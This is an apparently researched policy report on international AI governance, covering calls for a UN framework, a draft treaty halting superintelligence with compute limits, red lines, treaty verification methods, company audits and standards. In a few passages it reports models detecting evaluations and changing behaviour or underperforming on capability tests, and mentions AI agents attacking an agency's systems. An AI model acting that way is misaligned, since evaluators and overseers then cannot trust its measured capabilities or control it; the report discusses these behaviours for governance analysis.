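On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

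Guterres went into more detail at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists his proposals as common baselines for frontier AI, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and accountability for the companies that build the systems. He wanted governments to use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to achieve these goals. He asked for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but for AI risk in general he called for a "framework", which could mean a treaty or a political declaration.

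A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough for a declaration. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, and the review of the Global Digital Compact that September both fall before his deadline. The General Assembly could adopt a non-binding text at the review, and governments that wanted binding rules could later turn parts of it into a treaty.

The summit in Barbados also showed what smaller countries would want in return. Its host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants wanted frontier models to stay under human control and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. In a joint appeal, they asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

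Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and the UN has not yet chosen his successor. Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Security Council was still considering eight candidates. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica, led the Council's tenth informal poll on 30 November with 11 votes for and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could veto her.

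Grynspan runs UNCTAD, the UN trade agency. In September, after OpenAI's agents had targeted its system, UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting. This suggests that Grynspan has some sympathy for firmer rules, but an agency's reaction to an attack on itself is weak evidence of what its head would do as Secretary-General.

Another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, was more explicit in September, when she called for regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons and said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). Tonga nominated A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat, but she was not among the top three in the November poll.

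### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that the result could be human extinction. Under their agreement, governments would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, which might take decades.

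The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join over time, and the council could admit some that have significant power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues want the halt to be worldwide because they expect competitors elsewhere to catch up otherwise. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

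The main limits apply to compute, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The last column below shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to complete a training run of each size. It assumes each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its peak speed at a common level of precision.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than two weeks or so |
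| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than four years |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's maximum, and crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. Under the draft agreement, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the maximum.

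Members would also have to find the AI chips that already exist and track every new one. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By the table's arithmetic, a cluster of 16 could pass the lower threshold unnoticed in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one. A thousand chips could reach the upper threshold in a little over three weeks, so the agreement depends on finding large clusters. Members would look for them by combining company reports with intelligence and inspections.

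Limits on chips alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes it harder to check whether members are complying. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

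A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. If it worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Members that broke the rules would face similar pressure. Members can stop trading with a non-member without its consent, and the Montreal Protocol already restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members.

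Countries would adopt these requirements in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving on to the full limits as political support grew. The draft acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and the world had strong protections against misuse.

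The staged approach is politically sensible but conflicts with another part of the argument. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were warning that their employers believed they might be close to that point. If the companies are right, countries that begin with a few years of transparency could reach the full limits too late for limits on training to be enough.

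### Red lines

Other campaigners want to ban specific dangers rather than large training runs. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The signatories wanted governments to agree on clear and enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, governments have not done so.

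The organisers gave examples of possible red lines and left the final list to governments. Some examples concerned uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, impersonation of people and control over nuclear weapons. Others concerned the systems themselves, including AI that can copy itself without human approval and AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

The idea also has roots in human rights law. In 2021 the UN's human rights office recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with that law, and a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems. Hickok and colleagues describe the office's report as a foundational resource for organisations that campaign for red lines.

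A red line, such as a ban on AI that copies itself, is much easier for a minister to explain than a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, and may only find out what a model can do after training it. Governments would have to agree on a test for each red line and on how close to it a developer may go. A compute limit avoids this difficulty by banning large models whether or not they turn out to be dangerous.

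A separate public statement in late 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a way to implement such a ban. The two approaches could work together, with red lines stating what governments want to prevent and compute limits keeping developers from getting close to it.

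### An AI version of the nuclear bargain

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. Anyone drafting a similar treaty for AI has to decide what countries without frontier AI, such as Kenya or Brazil, would get for agreeing not to acquire it.

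"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the American legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, would have states regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to stop non-members from undermining these commitments. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest that members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

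Guaranteed access to AI could be a worthwhile reward for joining a treaty. People in most countries can already use American or Chinese models over the internet, but foreign governments can cut off that access, as US export controls did for two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. A treaty could guarantee access to models and give poorer countries computing power of their own, which the market does not, though it would need reliable funding. The shared chip pools that participants in Barbados proposed would be a modest start.

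The nuclear treaty also allows five countries to keep their weapons, an inequality that many other members resent. The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop large training runs like everyone else. But their companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained, and other countries could not build models to match them. A treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring the companies to offer those models to all members on the same terms, although wider access would also make misuse easier.

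### Would the limits stay useful?

Methods improve, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. If *C* is the amount needed when the agreement starts, the amount needed after *t* years is *C*/3^*t*. The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, assuming the same speed for 16 H100 chips as before.

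| Years after the start | Compute for the same capability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About four years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | About five months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | About eight weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | About 18 days |

After four years, a small unmonitored cluster could do work in less than three weeks that had once taken four years. Soon afterwards, the compute required would fall below the lower threshold, and the developer would not need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

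The council could lower the thresholds, and with only two members at first it could act faster than a conference of 190 states. But each reduction would bring more chips under monitoring, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the draft describes as undesirable. The draft's main solution is the research ban. If the ban works, methods will stop improving and the table will no longer apply. The compute limits therefore depend on the research ban, which is the part of the agreement governments would find hardest to check, since a new training method may consist of a few pages of mathematics.

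Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. A limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computation. Scher and colleagues accept that growing use of this method could weaken the agreement, and they argue for adopting it soon.

### What would a halt cost?

A halt lasting decades would delay medicines and scientific discoveries that more capable AI might produce, and some people would die waiting for them. Existing models and narrow systems would still provide many benefits, but a ban on larger models would sometimes block both a danger and its remedy. For example, Anthropic's flaw-finding model can help defenders as well as attackers, and it almost certainly took far more compute than the draft allows.

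Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, which means most put the chance lower. The argument also depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would justify a long delay, but a halt that mainly drove research into secret military projects might save very few lives. The draft acknowledges that leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

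Enforcement would also give a few governments a great deal of power. They would monitor the world's AI chips, track researchers and decide which research is legal. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

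That reply is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so to others, because the surveillance would begin at once and the danger it prevents might be far away. The safeguards also need someone able to enforce them against the United States and China. Countries that supply essential equipment might have enough influence to do this if they sat on the council from the start. One example is the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips.

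Finally, states outside the treaty could catch up while its members stood still. The best protection is that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them, so an outsider would struggle if all the main suppliers joined. Chips that outsiders already owned would remain a problem, especially as better training methods made them more useful.

A member that left the treaty would be more dangerous than most outsiders, because it could keep its data centres and soon start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other members a decade or more of warning, but it would also take away the AI services people use now. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips and relying on other members to detect a new training run and respond before it finishes.

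## Could inspectors tell whether a country was keeping an AI treaty?

With today's tools, inspectors could probably find most large AI data centres and count the chips in them, but they could not prove what those chips had been computing. They would need to know that to enforce a limit on training. Most ideas for solving this problem borrow from nuclear inspection.

### How the IAEA inspects

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the declaration against what is there. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should hold 105 kg. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb,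 which is 8 kg for plutonium.

This accounting works only for material that the country has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme that routine visits had missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples there. Each country decides whether to accept it, so inspectors can see much more in some countries than in others.

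IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone. They report to the agency's Board of Governors, whose 35 member countries can refer a breach to the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's kind of nuclear verification from arms control, in which rival states check each other's weapons under rules they have negotiated. Such checks can be very intrusive, as they were under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often mix the two. Checking that Brazil's data centres stay below a limit would resemble the IAEA's usual work,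 but checking the United States and China would be closer to arms control.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and large buildings. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect large training runs, sellers can withhold chips, and treaty limits can be based on the number of operations. Supply is also concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories in the world making advanced processors in 2023.

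The comparison with uranium no longer holds once training ends. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it leaves the original intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users can also modify a downloaded model with so little computing power that an inspector would not notice.

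Inspectors need to catch a prohibited training run before it finishes. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if they find it after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn of the violation too late for a warning.

An AI model's capability is also much harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model and its training records does not solve this. Most proposals therefore use compute as a rough substitute for capability.

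### Why proposals limit both clusters and training runs

A cluster's speed and the total computation in a training run are different quantities. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write the first as FLOPS, operations per second, and the second as FLOP. The time a run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed in use).

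Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation required to a third each year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at that rate of improvement, to train an equally capable model two years later.

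| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About five years | Six to seven months |
| 1,000 | About 29 days | About three days |
| 10,000 | About three days | About eight hours |
| 100,000 | About seven hours | About 46 minutes |

If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, a company with 10,000 idle chips could break it over a long weekend, and a monthly inspection would come too late. Limiting the size of unmonitored clusters as well gives inspectors time, because someone with 16 chips would need years to finish a prohibited run. The treaty would still need the training limit, which covers a run's total computation wherever the chips are. Otherwise a developer could run a small cluster for a very long time or connect many small clusters, and 625 clusters of 16 chips contain 10,000 chips.

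Connecting distant clusters slows training, but less than it used to. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest data centres.

Better algorithms weaken both limits. To keep the five-year delay after two years of progress, a treaty would have to reduce the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests and lower the compute limit when a model reached a given score with less computation than before. But the panel could underestimate a model that performs worse when it detects a test. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that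 such tests are imprecise and recommend a large safety margin.

### Five ways to check

The readiness ratings in this table come from Ansari's review of 20 hardware methods, except the one for whistleblowing, which the review does not cover.

| Method | Does it exist today? | What it reveals about a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Trade data are usable now; a full register needs engineering but no new research | How much computing power it has and how fast this is growing |
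| Power use and imagery | Usable now for finding large sites | Where its data centres are and how heavily it uses them |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Potentially the most, including military and commercial work |
| Reports produced by the chips | Needs research; no working prototype for treaty use | Little from one report, more from many combined |
| Protected whistleblowing | Some national laws, but no international channel for AI | Whatever an insider decides to disclose |

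#### Chip registers and supply-chain records

A register of advanced chips would be the closest AI equivalent to accounting for nuclear material. It would give each chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could compare the register with customs data and manufacturers' sales data, and ask about any missing chips.

Chips could also help inspectors confirm where the chips are. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

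A register would miss smuggled chips and any that owners failed to declare when it began. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, as Gomes reports. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. A single network of that size, if undetected, could supply a cluster large enough to break the 2025 draft agreement.

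#### Power use and imagery

An Nvidia H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Electricity records show that demand, and infrared cameras outside the building can detect the heat. Satellites can also photograph construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment. A state reveals little by accepting these checks, because rivals can already do many of them without its permission.

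This method would miss small clusters. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, which a small business could also use. The method also cannot show what a large site is computing, since a climate simulation uses power much as an AI training run does. Software that analyses power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators co-operated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

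Even software that was 95% accurate would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 supposedly ordinary data centres were secretly training AI, and the software classified both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the secret sites and about 50 of the others. Inspectors would have to visit all of these roughly 60 sites or accept that they might miss a real one.

#### On-site inspection

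Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, see how they are connected, take hardware samples and compare computer logs with what the state declared. Regular visits are technically possible today. The main limits are staff and time, because there are too few inspectors to be everywhere and a training run on 10,000 chips can finish between visits. Inspectors also can visit only the sites that have been found.

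Visits are the hardest method for governments to accept. To check one training run, inspectors may need to learn how many chips a site has, how the chips communicate and what else they are used for. A cluster that serves customers may also serve an intelligence agency. Daley explains that inspections could expose a country's bottlenecks, its national-security facilities and the working methods of its best laboratories.

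Similar concerns helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could tolerate and how much spying it would risk, rather than by scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

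Daley expects AI to make this conflict worse. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which confirms the first state's fear. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. Opponents of a treaty can also present each remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

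As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing checks that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. No one yet knows whether this would work against a determined government. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a version of this idea. A data centre that both sides have checked and trust would analyse sensitive records and release only the answer that the treaty requires.

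#### Reports produced by the chips

A chip could record its own use. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but its engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can tamper with them. For a treaty, designers would add a protected processor that counts operations and signs each report with a secret key. The signature would let an inspector confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody had changed it.

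In another version, the chips periodically save a copy of the partly trained model and a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors later repeat a few sections of the training on a trusted cluster and check whether the results match the fingerprints. This lets them confirm how a developer trained the model without repeating the whole run.

Tools like these might also help inspectors check simpler claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that certain chips are only running existing models, not training new ones. If the tools worked, a state could keep its data centres running without showing inspectors its code.

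Reports from chips would not cover chips without the new hardware, including most of those already installed. A government with a specialised laboratory could also tamper with individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be very expensive. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore thinks the aim should be to reveal tampering, as with an IAEA seal, which cannot prevent a break-in but shows that one has happened.

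Some designs go further and let an outside authority slow or disable chips whose licence has expired, whereas the IAEA cannot remotely shut down a reactor. Ansari expects many countries to reject these designs as a threat to their sovereignty, since the states that make the chips would gain power over everyone else's computers.

#### Protected whistleblowing

An employee may know about a secret cluster, false records or a banned research project that power monitoring would miss. Whistleblowing is therefore especially useful for checking compliance with the research ban in the 2025 draft agreement, because hardware checks can detect little of that research. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that employees of frontier companies be able to report risks to public safety or national security to government offices without fear of retaliation.

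California's 2025 law on frontier AI already protects some employees who report serious dangers. But reporting to the national government helps little if that government is breaking the treaty. An international body would need its own secure channel for reports, a way to check them without exposing unrelated secrets, and perhaps somewhere for whistleblowers to live afterwards.

Nuclear inspectors have benefited from outside tips. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz, which Iran had not declared. But tips are unpredictable, because people may be too frightened or too loyal to speak, and a small team may contain nobody who objects. AI systems that automate research would also leave fewer people who know what a laboratory is doing.

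### Auditing the companies

Two legal scholars have proposed a model that relies more on oversight of companies. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published the following day, they propose putting this restraint into practice through constraints on frontier AI development and deployment that the parties can verify, report and submit to independent audit.

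Auditors can check whether a company followed rules about process without deciding how dangerous its model is. For example, they can check whether it ran a required safety test or waited 60 days before using a new model. The argument about rational choice is weaker because the payoffs of the race are disputed. Daley notes that a country which expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept monitoring, while the country behind it may welcome the warning it would provide.

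Process audits also depend on knowing about all of a company's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. He argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI development needs such reports, unless the plan is to switch the chips off. Even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on chips that nobody monitors.

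In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which each company logs every computing job, with the chips and hours it used, and auditors check the log. In their example, a company that now uses 66% of its computing power to make AI more capable would reduce this to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. They concede that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

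An error of that size would be tolerable for a slowdown, since 26% is still far below 66%, but it would be too large for a strict ban. A company that hid 6% of its 100,000 chips could use those 6,000 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days.

American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards. The auditors could gain experience that a treaty body would need later, but Beijing is unlikely to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay.

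### How long the missing tools would take

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that reliably meter their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. If work had begun when he published his review in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. AI may speed up design, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace those in use.

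The delay creates a second problem. Today a few companies in a few countries could build monitoring into almost every advanced chip. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and if production spreads, a country could make chips without the monitoring. Ansari warns that this could happen at about the time the new tools are ready.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is already working on verification technology. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise, surveys the work in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and concludes that none of it is ready to use. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stay off.

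Shutting data centres down would be much easier to verify than permitted use, because a data centre without power gives off no heat. But a shutdown would also cut off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses AI. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen under supervision, so their main benefit may be to limit the disruption enough for governments to consider a treaty.

### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

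Most countries have no spy satellites and no specialists who could examine a data centre. A shared inspectorate would give them evidence about the United States and China. It could also keep the chip register and apply the same methods everywhere, and its staff would build experience over decades.

Gomes supports a body with functions similar to the IAEA's for a different reason. He argues that if governments only restrict access to AI models, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unsupervised copies. He prefers to keep models widely available and put safeguards in the hardware, with an international institution to oversee them. His approach would suit poorer countries, which can often run an existing model but cannot train one, but it relies on the chip technology furthest from being ready.

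The main objection is that the IAEA has never done what its AI equivalent would have to do, which is concentrate on inspecting the United States and China. It mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it does not verify the American or Chinese arsenals. If an AI inspectorate found a breach and referred it to the Security Council, the United States or China could veto the response.

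An AI body would also have to act much faster than the IAEA, whose board normally meets five times a year. That schedule is reasonable when a country needs months to turn diverted material into a bomb, but a prohibited run on 10,000 chips could be over in three days. The AI body would need continuous monitoring and consequences that its members had agreed on in advance, such as an immediate challenge inspection or the suspension of chip sales.

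Some opponents reject the aim as well as the method. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from AI's potential to make a state far more powerful, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. The prospect of that power tempts states to cheat, which is a good reason to refuse a treaty that nobody can verify. It is a weaker reason to oppose building verification tools, since a government that distrusts its rival has a strong interest in knowing what the rival is training.

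The two powers could start with something less demanding than a cap. Daley describes an agreement in which each would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a joint technical staff monitor it. The staff would compare reports with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match. Both countries could keep developing AI, so a missed run would do less damage than under a ban. The agreement would still need help from other countries that host many chips.

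Governments can also test verification tools before they agree on any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before a treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force. Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They want AI specialists to do their technical work now, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. An AI version of the 1988 experiment could use a computing cluster built for the purpose, with no secrets on it. One side would hide a large training run among ordinary work, and the other would try to find it.

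## What can standard-setting bodies achieve without a treaty?

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for a product or process. Countries can use one without a treaty, and companies can adopt one without waiting for their governments. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a standard alone would not stop a developer that wanted to race ahead. But standards can specify how developers test AI and what records they keep, and in some industries companies now have to meet them to do business across borders.

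### Who writes AI standards

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO says the committee was founded in 2017 and that ANSI, the American national standards body, runs its secretariat. An ISO page from December 2020 lists 31 participating countries, 16 observers and six published standards. Each country belongs through one national standards body, which may be a private organisation, as in the United States, or part of the government, as in China. Experts, many of them paid by their employers for the time, write the drafts, and the national bodies vote on them.

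The members of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are governments. Companies can pay to join and help with drafting, but only governments vote on standards that touch on policy or regulation. At IEEE, a professional association of engineers, countries have no vote. A group of individual engineers or company representatives votes on each standard, which passes if at least 75% of the group return a ballot and 75% of those voting approve.

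Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) called technical standards and audit protocols "foundational" for safe AI in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, their summary of a meeting that ITU organised with 53 UN entities. They also wanted the standards and protocols to adapt to rapid technological change, which is difficult for committees that work by consensus.

### From proposal to publication

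The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, describes six broad stages that standards bodies share in developing a standard. First, someone proposes a standard and must show that it meets a need, fits the body's remit and has people to work on it. A working group of experts then writes a draft. At ISO, the committee comments on the draft and tries to reach consensus before sending it to every national member for three months of comment and a vote.

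Under ISO's voting rules, at least two-thirds of the committee's participating countries must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Suppose 30 countries sit on the committee, and 22 vote for the draft and 8 against. Ten other countries also vote, four of them against. The draft meets the first requirement but fails the second, because 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, are negative, and it goes back to the committee. No country has a veto, unlike in the Security Council, but a fairly small group can hold up a text.

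ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, went through these steps. Public comments in Britain were due by 2 January 2023 (AI Standards Hub), the final draft followed on 22 September (iTeh Standards, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2023), and the 51-page standard was published on 18 December (IEC, 2023). The process therefore took almost a year from the comment deadline to publication, not counting the time spent writing the draft.

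Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) sets out requirements for organisations of any size that provide or use AI to establish, maintain and continually improve an AI management system. To meet these requirements, a hospital that buys software to read X-rays would have to decide who is responsible for it, assess the risks and check that its own rules work. An outside auditor can then certify the hospital.

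The same text of ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a frontier developer, which limits what a certificate can prove. The standard sets no maximum error rate and does not prohibit any model abilities. A company could run its risk assessments on time, keep excellent records and still train a model it cannot control.

### How voluntary standards become binding

Governments can write a standard into law, reward companies that follow it, or require it of their own suppliers. A health ministry could buy AI only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, while uncertified suppliers could still sell to other buyers. An insurer could charge certified companies less or refuse to cover the rest, but it would need evidence that certified companies cause fewer losses, and there is little such evidence for a new technology.

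Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate products should generally base their rules on relevant international standards. Doing so strengthens a government's position if another country complains that the rules are disguised protectionism. Whoever writes the international standard can therefore shape laws in countries that took no part in drafting it.

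A country that blocked AI imports on safety grounds might have to defend the decision at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that a WTO panel would consider how important the protected interest is, how much the measure helps, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They expect a restriction based on agreed international standards to pass if it reduces the risk effectively. But they accept that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI, and the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019.

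### The EU's missed deadlines

The European Union has gone furthest in tying AI standards to law. Under its AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that the method is good enough. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards, and the European Commission reviews each one before citing it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

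| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updated its request and set a later deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted shortcuts, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI |
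| October 2026 | The Official Journal cited EN 18286, which gave it legal effect |
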